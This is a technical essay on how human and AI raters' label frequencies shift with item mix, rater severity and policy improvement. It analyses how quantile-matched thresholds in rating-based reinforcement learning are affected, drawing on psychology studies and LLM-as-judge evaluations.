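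After days of protests by students and schools, Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August, four days after the A level results came out. Ofqual later concluded in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) that appeals had been essential for students whose grades the model might have got wrong, because schools could have presented more evidence. The boards never used that appeals process, because each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Since no grade could now be lower than the teacher's, at least 13.9% of A level grades had to be A*, and students at schools that had graded generously kept their advantage.

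## Do label frequencies reflect the items or the rater's habits?

Label frequencies reflect both the items and the rater's habits. A rater's criteria can shift with the mix of items, and two people who see identical items can use the labels in very different proportions. Quantile matching can still reproduce one rater's labels in many such cases, but the thresholds may be a poor guide to how good the items are.

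### Range-frequency theory

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people rate an item by comparing it with the other items they have seen. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the judgement of item *i* as

$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i .$$

$R_i$ is the item's place in the range shown, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. White and colleagues rescale predicted returns the same way, but here the calculation applies to the rater's own impressions. $F_i$ is the item's percentile rank, the share of items shown that are below it. The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. On a five-point scale, the rating is $1 + 4J_i$.

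Suppose a clip lies 40% of the way from the worst clip to the best, so *R* is 0.4. It might rank above 80% of the clips in a poor batch, but only 20% in a good one. With *w* = 0.5, *J* is 0.6 in the poor batch and 0.3 in the good one. The clip's rating therefore drops from 3.4 to 2.2 when the other clips are better.

The second part of the formula pushes raters towards using all the labels equally often. If *w* were 0, *J* would be the percentile rank, and dividing it into five equal intervals would put a fifth of the items under each label, however good or bad they were.

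Parducci tested the theory mostly with simple stimuli, such as squares of different sizes. One group saw mostly small squares and another mostly large ones, with some squares shown to both. In four such comparisons, the group that saw mostly small squares rated a medium square higher by 16% to 26% of the scale. The largest shift is more than one step on a six-category scale. Parducci and Douglas Wedell reported in 1986 that the shift grows as the number of categories falls. This matters for rating-based reinforcement learning, where raters often have only a few labels.

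The range has its own effect, which Parducci demonstrated with money. Participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but their mean ratings were 4.5 and 3.4. Percentile ranks always average about one half, so the theory attributes this gap entirely to the range:

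$$\bar J = 0.5 + w(\bar R - 0.5).$$

Fourteen cents is above the middle of the first range and below the middle of the second. With *w* = 0.5, the formula predicts means of about 4.5 and 3.5.

It also predicts that better prizes can make people less satisfied. If half of the 21-cent prizes in the first group became 30-cent prizes, the mean rating should fall from 4.5 to 4.0, because every other prize would be lower in the range. Similarly, one outstanding clip could lower a rater's opinion of the others.

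### Where the thresholds go

Suppose a rater labels each clip in a poor batch and a good batch as "bad" or "good", with the boundary at *J* = 0.5. Quality runs from 0 to 1 in both batches. The share of clips with quality *x* or less, $F(x)$, is $1-(1-x)^2$ in the poor batch and $x^2$ in the good one. The rater's criterion is the quality at which $wx + (1-w)F(x) = 0.5$. With *w* = 0.5, the criterion solves $x^2 - 3x + 1 = 0$ for the poor batch and $x^2 + x - 1 = 0$ for the good one.

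| Rater | Criterion, poor batch | Called "bad" | Criterion, good batch | Called "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range only (*w* = 1) | 0.50 | 75% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Compromise (*w* = 0.5) | 0.38 | 62% | 0.62 | 38% |
| Frequency only (*w* = 0) | 0.29 | 50% | 0.71 | 50% |

If the reward model ranks the clips correctly, matching each batch separately finds the rater's criterion in every case, and so models the rater accurately. But the label frequencies understate the difference between the batches for the second rater and don't show it at all for the third.

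A threshold can mislabel clips when an engineer uses it outside the batch that produced it. For the second rater, applying the poor batch's threshold of 0.38 to the good batch mislabels 24% of the clips. Pooling the two batches, if they are equal in size, gives a threshold of 0.5, which the rater used in neither batch, and mislabels 13% of the clips in each.

In principle, someone who knows *w* can undo the effect of the other items by rearranging the formula to $R = (J - (1-w)F)/w$. The ratings of 3.4 and 2.2 then both give $R = 0.4$. This doesn't work if *w* is 0, and it requires knowing which items the rater had in mind.

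### Does the theory apply to judgements of performance?

Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, found a similar shift when 160 American undergraduates rated the performance of imaginary students from their exam scores. Some raters saw a class with mostly low scores, and others saw a class with mostly high scores. Both classes included the same 40 students who had taken two exams. These students got higher ratings in the low-scoring class, even though the scale had nine labels with descriptions from "very very bad" to "very very good".

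Mellers and Birnbaum also asked whether the raters saw the students differently or only labelled them differently. They estimated how much each exam score contributed to a rater's impression and got nearly identical values for the two classes. Only the step from impression to label changed, which in the terms used here means that latent quality stayed the same and the criteria moved. The order of the students can therefore be reliable even when the label frequencies are not.

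Not every rater followed the average pattern. Range-frequency theory predicts that raters of the weak class will separate poor students more finely than good ones, because most of the class is at the poor end, and 39 of 52 raters did so. The theory predicts the opposite for the strong class, and 37 of 54 raters showed that pattern.

The psychologist Gert Haubensak explained such shifts differently. He proposed that people settle on a scale after the first few items and then try to stick to it. Common items are more likely to come early, so a mostly poor set would lead to lower criteria even if nobody kept track of percentile ranks. The difference matters for matching because, if he is right, the criteria would stay roughly fixed after the start, and a rater who saw a representative sample first could keep the same criteria for later batches.

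The effect may also be weaker for experienced raters than the laboratory findings suggest. A participant judging squares has little to compare them with except the other squares in the session, while someone who has watched robots for years can compare a clip with ones they remember. A precise definition, such as "good means no falls", also makes ratings depend less on comparison.

### The same clips with different labels

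Raters also differ when the items are the same. The clearest example from reinforcement learning is the user study for R4, the rating method without thresholds. Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate clips of one or both of two simulated robots, Reacher (an arm that moves to a target) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). Everyone who rated a robot read the same description of good and bad behaviour and got the same clips, 159 for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, although they could skip any they were unsure about.

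Participants chose how many labels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The reported averages were 6.22 for Reacher and 6.57 for Hopper. The study lists seven people for Reacher and six for Hopper, and no whole numbers of labels could give those averages, so the figures may include other raters or contain a mistake. Participants used the labels very unevenly, and some gave a label to only one clip.

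Since the clips were the same, these differences come almost entirely from the raters. This favours matching, because people who rate the same clips are like students who sit both forms of a test. Matching percentiles is therefore a reasonable way to translate one person's 4 labels into another's 12. Kharyal and colleagues warn that the raw labels are not comparable between people.

Rare labels make the thresholds fragile, however. Kharyal and colleagues trained each reward model on 100 randomly chosen ratings. If someone rated all 159 Reacher clips and used a label only once, the random sample would omit that label 37% of the time. When the sample includes the label, matching has to fit the label's interval around a single clip.

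Participants could also extend the scale downwards. Someone who had rated the worst clips 0 could start using −1 after seeing something worse. Suppose 20 of 100 clips deserve −1, spread evenly through the session, but the rater introduces the label after 60 clips. By then, 12 of those 20 clips have already received a 0, so only 8 receive a −1. Matching then sets the lowest threshold so that 8% of clips fall below it, although 20% would fall below it by the rater's new standard.

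People often gave different labels to clips that earned similar rewards in the simulator. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences the simulator's reward misses, but raters could equally have been applying the labels inconsistently.

### Severity, central tendency and extreme responding

Psychologists have names for the most common rating habits. Severity means giving lower labels than other raters give to the same items, and leniency is the opposite. Central tendency means avoiding the end labels, while extreme responding means favouring them.

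In the simplest case, raters' habits differ only in the criteria they use. The table assumes that quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that four raters label the same large set of clips without mistakes.

| Rater | Criteria | "Bad" | "Ok" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −0.52 and 0.52 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Severe | 0 and 1.05 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Central tendency | −1.28 and 1.28 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
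| Extreme responding | −0.13 and 0.13 | 45% | 10% | 45% |

With an accurate reward model, matching puts the thresholds exactly at each rater's criteria. A threshold of 1.05 for "good" is right for predicting the severe rater's labels, but it is 0.52 too high for finding clips that the reference rater would call "good" and misses half of them.

A habit can also change the label after the rater has judged the clip. Suppose a cautious rater has the same criteria as the reference rater, −0.52 and 0.52, but gives an end label to only one in three of the clips that deserve one and labels the rest "ok". The frequencies are again 10%, 80% and 10%, so matching again puts the thresholds at −1.28 and 1.28. This time the thresholds don't even describe the rater's own criteria. They also predict the labels poorly, because a clip above 1.28 gets "good" only a third of the time, the same as a clip at 0.6.

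Both patterns seem to occur in an experiment on AI raters. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The official scores ran from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Each score had 100 drawings, except 0, which had 97, so a rater who agreed with the official scores would have used all six labels almost equally often.

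OpenAI's GPT-5 used the end labels much less. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Some errors in this direction are inevitable, because any wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 5 must be too low. But 34.0% of GPT-5's scores were wrong toward the middle, compared with 25.6% for an image model trained on official scores.

At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 looks like a rater with an unusually low threshold between 0 and 1. It gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings with a true score of 0 and only 2 of those with a true score of 1, so a threshold partway through the true zeros describes it fairly well. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings with a true score of 5 and 26 of those with a true score of 4. A model that ranked the drawings perfectly and gave the same number of fives would give all 48 to true fives, so it would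 describe GPT-5 poorly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a scoring habit and not a failure of perception, since GPT-5 is clearly able to give a 5. But GPT-5 gave fives to true fours and true fives at about the same rate, as would a rater who couldn't tell them apart. Showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each score raised its accuracy on true fives from 22% to 52%, but on true zeros only from 35% to 41%. The examples might have corrected a habit or taught the model what a perfect clock looks like.

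### Estimating severity from shared items

The many-facet Rasch model separates a rater's severity from the quality of the items. In the form that Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use for summaries of news articles, the log-odds of score *c* + 1 against score *c* are

$$\ln\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c .$$

This is another adjacent-category logit, where $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary *i*, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater *r*, and $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension *d*, such as fluency or relevance. The last term, $\tau_c$, is a threshold that all raters share. On a single dimension, a rater's threshold is $\rho_r + \tau_c$ plus a constant, so greater severity raises all of that rater's thresholds by the same amount.

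Shared items are what make it possible to estimate severity. Suppose raters A and B both label a clip of quality θ as "bad" or "good". Leaving out the terms they share, the chance that only A says "good", divided by the chance that only B does, is

$$\frac{e^{\theta-\rho_A}}{e^{\theta-\rho_B}} = e^{\rho_B-\rho_A}.$$

Clip quality cancels out when two raters are compared on the same clips. If A calls 30 of them "good" that B does not, and B calls 10 "good" that A does not, then B is more severe by ln(30/10), or about 1.1.

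Suppose each rater also labels 1,000 other clips, a different set for each, and both call 40% "good". The two raters look the same from the label frequencies alone. The shared clips show that B is stricter, so B's other clips were probably better. Shared clips work like anchor items in test equating, and they can also link two raters indirectly, through a third.

The model measures severity only relative to other raters or to a chosen reference. If all raters are equally lenient, their leniency can't be detected from the ratings. The basic model also can't represent central tendency or extreme responding, because those habits change the distances between a rater's thresholds. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes versions that add such response styles, differences in consistency, or changes in severity over time. It also notes that the usual models assume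 a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they see the items. Raters who behave as Parducci or Haubensak describe would violate that assumption.

### How much do AI raters differ?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored them 30 points above the human graders, and the most severe scored them 189 points below. But all the models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference between two sets of scores doesn't affect their correlation, so correlation can't be used to measure severity.

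On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained human graders differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe of 11 AI graders differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison is a little unfair, because the extremes of a larger group are bound to be further apart. Sunkavalli also compares standard deviations and finds that the AI graders still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans.

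However, a model's severity can depend on how its instructions are worded. Rewording the English instructions considerably changed the models' order from lenient to severe, but rewording the Portuguese ones left it nearly the same.

The direction varies between tasks too. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five AI judges were more lenient than human experts on 302 answers. One of them, Grok 4.3, made large errors in both directions that nearly cancelled out, so its unreliability didn't show in its average. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was the most lenient scorer on both tasks, an older kind of machine-learning program was the strictest, and the human scorers were in between.

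AI judges also cluster their scores in part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on a scale from 1 to 10 and reports that the better answer in each pair often scored above 8, and the worse one only slightly lower. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a preference for the score 4 and reports that changing the order of the grading criteria had little effect on the overall distribution of scores for most judges.

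Sunkavalli shows that measurements of central tendency can easily mislead. On the Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. But an essay can be in the top fifth partly because its human grader was too generous, and any other grader would then tend to score it lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's grades and compared the models' scores with a second person's. All 11 models still compressed the scale on two sets of essays, but the third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse.

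In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated several thousand social media comments on ten questions, such as how far a comment dehumanised its target. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated Rasch thresholds were out of order. In an adjacent-category model, this means some middle answers are never the most probable, however hateful the comment. Matched thresholds would hide this problem, because they come from cumulative shares and so can never be out of order. An answer that the models used for 3% of comments would get its own narrow interval, as if it marked a distinct level of hatefulness.

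Label frequencies can also differ between groups that disagree about which items are best. Cong and colleagues compared 17 language models with eight people on the same 1,600 summaries. The two groups used the five scores in different proportions, and their estimates of the summaries' quality had a rank correlation of only 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 for just the seven larger models and the three expert raters. Matching the proportions would not resolve the disagreement about which summaries are better.

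With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays in the sample even though the human graders had passed them. Thresholds matched to Nova Lite's labels would reproduce its pass rate, which is correct if the goal is to model Nova Lite but badly wrong if the goal is to judge quality and the human grades are the standard. Those grades came from websites that mark practice essays, so they may not be a very good standard. But the result was similar on English essays marked by two trained graders. The typical AI grader failed 66% of all the essays even though the second human grader had passed them, while the first human grader did so for only 4%.

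## What happens to label frequencies as the policy improves?

As the policy improves, raters see better clips, and they may also change their criteria. White and colleagues set the thresholds using all the clips the rater has labelled so far, so if the criteria change, the thresholds will depend on labels given under both the old and new criteria.

### Better clips or higher standards?

Suppose clip quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6 early in training and between 4 and 10 later, and the rater labels the same number of clips in each stage. Suppose also that the reward model measures quality perfectly, so any errors come from matching the label frequencies.

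The first rater uses fixed cutoffs, labeling clips below 4 "bad", those between 4 and 7 "ok", and those above 7 "good".

| Clips | "Bad" | "Ok" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0 to 6) | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Later (4 to 10) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 33.3% | 41.7% | 25% |

A third of all the clips have a quality below 4 and three quarters have a quality below 7, so matching on the pooled clips recovers both criteria. Neither stage is enough alone, because no early clip reaches the criterion for "good". The early labels therefore show only that this criterion is at least 6, while the later labels show only that the criterion between "bad" and "ok" is at most 4.

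Applying the early frequencies to the later clips mislabels most of them. It labels two thirds of the later clips "bad", which puts the first threshold at 8, and labels none "good". The rater would call half of these clips "good" and none "bad".

The second rater divides each stage's clips into equal thirds, so the criteria are 2 and 4 early and 6 and 8 later. Range-frequency theory predicts this pattern for uniform quality if the rater compares each clip only with others from the same stage. The rater labels a clip with a quality of 5 "good" early and "bad" later. The label frequencies are the same in both stages, as they would be if the policy had not improved. A rater who could add labels, as in R4, might instead keep the old criteria and add a label above "good".

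For the second rater, matching on the pooled clips gives thresholds of 4 and 6. That rater's criterion between "bad" and "ok" rose from 2 for early clips to 6 for later ones, and the criterion between "ok" and "good" rose from 4 to 8, so neither threshold is right for either stage. The model reproduces the label totals exactly but mislabels two thirds of the clips, which is no better than labelling them at random. Using the later criteria for every clip would mislabel only one third, all of them early clips.

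The second rater's thresholds also depend on how many ratings come from each stage:

| Share of ratings from the early stage | Thresholds, fixed criteria | Thresholds, moving criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 and 7 | 2.5 and 4.8 |
| 50% | 4 and 7 | 4 and 6 |
| 20% | 4 and 7 | 5.2 and 7.5 |

If most ratings come early, the model rates later clips far too highly. With thresholds of 2.5 and 4.8, it labels 87% of them "good" and none "bad", while the rater still labels a third of them "bad". In practice, the reward model would also measure quality less accurately, because the second rater gives equally good clips opposite labels.

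### Judging a learner against its past behaviour

People who train a program by giving it feedback tend to give less as the program learns. They might be judging each action against what the program can already do, or getting tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) separated these explanations by asking people to react to the same action after different histories.

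Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50. Negative values stood for punishments such as scolding, positive values for rewards such as praise and treats, and 0 for doing nothing.

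Each participant trained the dog for three walks, which MacGlashan and colleagues had programmed in advance. The first two were both bad, both alright or both good, depending on the participant's group. The third was always alright, so its first step was the same for everyone. The feedback on that step was:

| First two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
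| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, people rewarded the step if the dog had been bad before and punished it otherwise. The two groups whose dog had not been bad before did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that standards keep rising as the dog improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

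$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its current policy π, and $V^\pi(s)$ is what it can expect if it follows π from the start. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 2, 5 and 8. The alright route then has an advantage of 3 for a dog that always takes the bad route, and −3 for a dog that always takes the good route.

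These signs agree with the experiment, but the advantage doesn't explain the middle group's feedback. If the dog has always taken the alright route, taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet this group gave the most negative feedback. Perhaps they were punishing the dog for ignoring their earlier corrections.

If ratings did measure the advantage, their average would not show whether the policy was improving. Averaged over the actions the policy itself chooses, the advantage is always zero:

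$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) = 0 .$$

Kolen's testing programme had the same problem, since it rescaled every month's marks to an average of 50.

MacGlashan and colleagues also designed a learning algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly. They used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours. COACH has no reward model, so it doesn't require feedback on an action to stay the same throughout training.

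The participants were teaching the dog rather than rating how well it walked. But people who rate clips for reinforcement learning may also think about how their labels will affect the robot. White and colleagues point out that a person can deliberately give high ratings to clips with rare states because this could help the robot explore. Once those states became common, the same person might rate such clips lower, although they were no worse.

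### Do people call more things "bad" when bad things become rare?

People's criteria can also shift when they are only classifying things, not teaching anyone. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In the first, students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each one was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, this share began to fall after 200 dots and was down to 6% from the 351st dot onwards. The second group then started calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers barely changed.

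The effect also occurred when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Two further studies found the same pattern with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the remaining faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

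In another study, Levari and colleagues asked some people to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and also offered some of them a chance to win $10 for being consistent. The effect persisted in both groups. Compared with giving no instruction, the effect on the main statistical measure was about 27% larger with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller with the instruction and the prize. So a reward for consistency may help somewhat, but asking for it is not enough.

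Similarly, as falls became rare, a rater of robot clips might start to label a stumble "bad" that they would once have labeled "ok". The share of "bad" labels would then shrink more slowly than the share of clips that were bad by the original standard. Real raters probably lie between the two in the earlier example, because the shift mostly affected ambiguous dots, and people still labeled clearly purple and clearly blue dots as before.

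*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a later paper, reports two successful replications of the basic effect with colours and finds that range-frequency theory can predict the size of the shift and how it develops over time. It also finds that an unequal mix of colours changes how similar the colours look to people who aren't sorting them into categories. This suggests that the items themselves may come to look different, so the shift may not be only a change in how people use the labels.

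The direction of the shift seems to depend on whether people find out if their answers were right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes an earlier experiment with coloured dots in which the target colour was rare. People who got feedback on every answer became less likely to call an ambiguous dot a target, while those who got none became more likely to. Someone rating clips by personal taste gets no feedback of this kind, because there is no correct answer. But if a company trains its raters by telling them which of their labels were wrong, they could become less likely to give an ambiguous clip a rare label.

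The evidence for social judgements is more mixed. In a 2022 study, 419 young women became more likely to call ambiguous female bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women and found a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect in the same direction. This result is weak evidence against the original finding, because the images that women found most ambiguous seldom appeared once thin bodies dominated.

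Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), note that other research found the effect in judgements of women's bodies but not men's, and suggest that culture may influence which standards move. They also describe a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare items also became more extreme. As a policy improves, by contrast, its failures will often become milder as well as rarer. If range-frequency theory is right, the narrower range would push the criteria up further.

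Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether a small neural network would behave like Levari's participants. They trained it on 1,000 numbers in two categories, with the first half balanced and the second half drawn mostly from one category. On an unbalanced test, it favoured the common category, recognising virtually all of its items but only 61% of those from the rare one. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence isn't enough to produce the human effect. However, the network learned from correct labels, which makes it more like the people who received feedback, and those people also became less likely to choose the rare category.

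### An AI rater that sees one clip at a time

In Luu and colleagues' system, ERL-VLM, Gemini assigns the ratings. For tasks with a simulated robot arm, each prompt contains one image and a description of the task, but none of the robot's earlier attempts, so Gemini can't rate more strictly in response to the robot's improvement. Any change in label frequencies during training must come from the images or from random variation in Gemini's answers.

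The share of "good" labels rose during training on all three robot-arm tasks (sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer and getting a ball into a goal). On simulated household tasks, "average" became more common but "good" hardly increased, because success comes only at the end of an attempt. In one successful 12-step attempt to pick up a mug, Gemini rated ten steps "bad", one "average" and one "good". A policy that succeeded every time would still get mostly "bad" labels, so a low share of "good" doesn't necessarily mean that the rater is strict or the policy is poor.

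Gemini's mistakes can also hide progress. Luu and colleagues compared its "bad" and "good" ratings of expert attempts with whether the task was complete at that moment. Gemini was right 90% of the time for the sweeping task, but only 65% for the drawer and 66.8% for the ball. Suppose it is right 65% of the time for successes and failures alike. Using the earlier formula for a rater who makes mistakes, the expected share of "good" labels is

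$$p = 0.3\,\theta + 0.35,$$

where θ is the true share of successes. As θ rises from 0 to 100%, the share of "good" labels rises only from 35% to 65%, although Gemini's criteria and accuracy haven't changed.

### When almost everything is "bad"

Early in training, "bad" labels dominate. Luu and colleagues found that learning was unstable at this stage and the reward model tended to predict "bad" for everything. They attribute this to batches in which every clip has the same label, making it impossible to place the thresholds sensibly.

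Rescaling returns separately in each batch gives the best clip a return of 1, even if raters labeled every clip in the batch "bad". The "bad" interval must then stretch from 0 to 1. In a mixed batch, a return of 1 would fall in the "good" interval, so the same rescaled return can get opposite labels in different batches.

Batches with only one label are common only when the imbalance is extreme. Each batch contains 512 rated clips. If 99% of the ratings are "bad" and the program picks clips at random, about 0.6% of batches contain no other label. If 99.9% are "bad", about 60% do. Single-label batches are therefore most likely at the start of training. But even at 99%, a typical batch has only about five clips with other labels, so the thresholds depend on very few clips.

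Luu and colleagues respond with stratified sampling so that each batch contains clips with every label. This works only after Gemini has used every label. On the robot-arm tasks, Gemini rates 50 images at a time, and at first it could rate all of them "bad". On the household tasks, missing labels were less of a problem because three human demonstrations of each task and about 1,000 ratings were available before the main training began.

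With stratified sampling, the label frequencies in a batch reflect the engineer's sampling plan instead of how often the rater chose each label. If the program draws a third of each batch from each of three labels, matching sets the thresholds so that each label covers a third of the batch.

Balancing the batch does no harm in the ideal case. For the rater with fixed criteria of 4 and 7, the thresholds stay close to 4 and 7, because adding more "good" clips also adds more high returns.

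If the rater makes mistakes, balancing can make the thresholds much worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 clips, 180 of the rater's 270 "good" labels were mistakes. If the program takes half of each batch from clips labeled "good" and half from the others, only about 17% of the clips in a batch meet the criterion. Matching still puts half of the batch above the threshold, including many clips that don't meet the criterion. With an accurate reward model, 46% of the original 1,000 clips end up above the threshold, compared with 27% without balancing and the correct 10%. The error would be smaller if the rater's mistakes were mostly about clips close to the criterion.

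Luu and colleagues also weighted the loss according to how common each label was and replaced cross-entropy with mean absolute error. For a clip whose label has predicted probability *p*, the new loss is 2(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 2, so wrong labels have limited influence. For the clip at 0.5 in the ten-clip example, the loss for a "good" label drops from 5.33 to 1.99, while the loss for a "bad" label drops only from 1.96 to 1.72.

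Luu and colleagues then tested the system on the robot-arm tasks with some of the changes removed. The new loss helped most. Stratified sampling and the weighted loss, which they removed together, helped mainly with the sweeping and drawer tasks. They present these results as learning curves, averaged over three runs with ten test attempts at each evaluation, and don't give the final success rates as numbers.

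Balancing may also help for reasons other than better thresholds. Stratified sampling moves the thresholds, but it also gives rare labels more influence on the loss, and the class weights affect the loss directly. To separate the effects, one could keep the balanced batches and the weights but set the thresholds on all the rated clips, as White and colleagues do.

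## How do the thresholds affect the learned reward?

A policy learns only from rewards, so the thresholds affect a robot's behaviour only if they change the learned rewards in a way that changes its choices.

### When is the order enough?

Only the order of the rewards matters when a program picks the best of several finished outputs. Some chatbots do this through best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model chooses one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for this. Moving an "ok" answer from 0.3 to 0.7 makes no difference if it still ranks below the "good" ones. But the paper also proves that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one when engineers use it to train the chatbot. Gradual training depends on the size of the differences between rewards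 as well as their order.

The spacing also matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot can walk slowly, which always earns "ok", or quickly, which earns "good" half the time and "bad" the other half, when it falls. The order of the labels doesn't determine which gait is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that choices between gambles of this kind determine the returns, except for their unit and zero point. If "bad" is worth 0 and "good" is worth 1, only the value of "ok" is unknown. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order, so they aren't enough when the environment involves chance.

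Comparisons that contain mistakes can reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. If people make fewer mistakes as the difference in return between two clips grows, and the exact pattern is known, then the share of mistakes shows how large that difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the assumed pattern and on having unlimited data.

Adding up rewards over time raises the same problem, even when nothing is random. Two "ok" clips in a row are worth more than a "bad" one followed by a "good" one if the reward for "ok" is above 0.5, and less if it is below.

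For chatbots, the trade-off is often between different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of one model that fixes a dangerous medical error and another that improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the medical correction might be worth 100 and each improvement in style only 0.2. They prove that no method can always choose the better model from rankings alone. They add that ordinary rating scales don't solve this, because a score of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a score of 1. Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement.

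Other decisions depend on the level of the reward. A program that can reject every answer has to know what counts as good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) fixes the reward for rejecting all the candidates at 0, so a positive reward means that an answer is acceptable. It lets the standard vary between prompts, because people tolerate more imperfection in some contexts than in others. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) also argues against a single cut-off, because reward scales vary greatly between prompts. It sets a benchmark reward κ and estimates the chance that a user accepts an answer with reward *v* as

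$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\ 1\right\}.$$

Every answer at or above the benchmark has a 100% chance, and an answer one unit below it has a 54% chance. A threshold between "bad" and "ok" could be the benchmark, but then any error in the threshold would directly change which answers users get.

The level also matters if a robot can end a task early, for example by falling over. If every step earns a positive reward, the robot gains by staying upright, but if the rewards are all negative, falling quickly can be the best policy. Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change one case into the other. When all the clips have the same length, this doesn't change White and colleagues' loss, because it shifts all the returns equally and the rescaling from 0 to 1 removes the shift.

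### A sure "ok" or a gamble

The spacing depends on the thresholds if they stay fixed during training. Consider an example with three labels, *k* = 30 and thresholds $t_1$ and $t_2$, in which the reward model can give each clip any return between 0 and 1 and trains until the loss stops falling.

As the earlier derivation showed, training pushes "bad" clips to 0 and "good" clips to 1, and an "ok" clip has a best return somewhere between them. For three labels, the condition for that return simplifies to

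$$Q_{\text{bad}}\; t_2 = Q_{\text{good}}\,(1-t_1).$$

Substituting the formula for the probabilities and solving for the return gives

$$R_{\text{ok}} = \frac{t_2 + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{t_2}{1-t_1}}{1+t_2-t_1}.$$

An even gamble between "bad" and "good" is always worth 0.5, so the position of "ok" decides which gait the robot should choose:

| Thresholds | Middle of the "ok" interval | Learned value of "ok" | Better choice |
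|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.71 | the sure "ok" |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no difference |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | the gamble |

With the thresholds in the top row, the robot should walk quickly only if its chance of success is above 71%. With those in the bottom row, 29% is enough.

If the predicted returns start out evenly spread between 0 and 1, matching produces the top row for a rater who calls 60% of clips "bad", 30% "ok" and 10% "good", and the bottom row for a rater with the opposite proportions. A rater who saw mostly poor clips would therefore end up with a cautious robot, and one who saw mostly good clips with a reckless one, even though neither expressed any opinion about risk.

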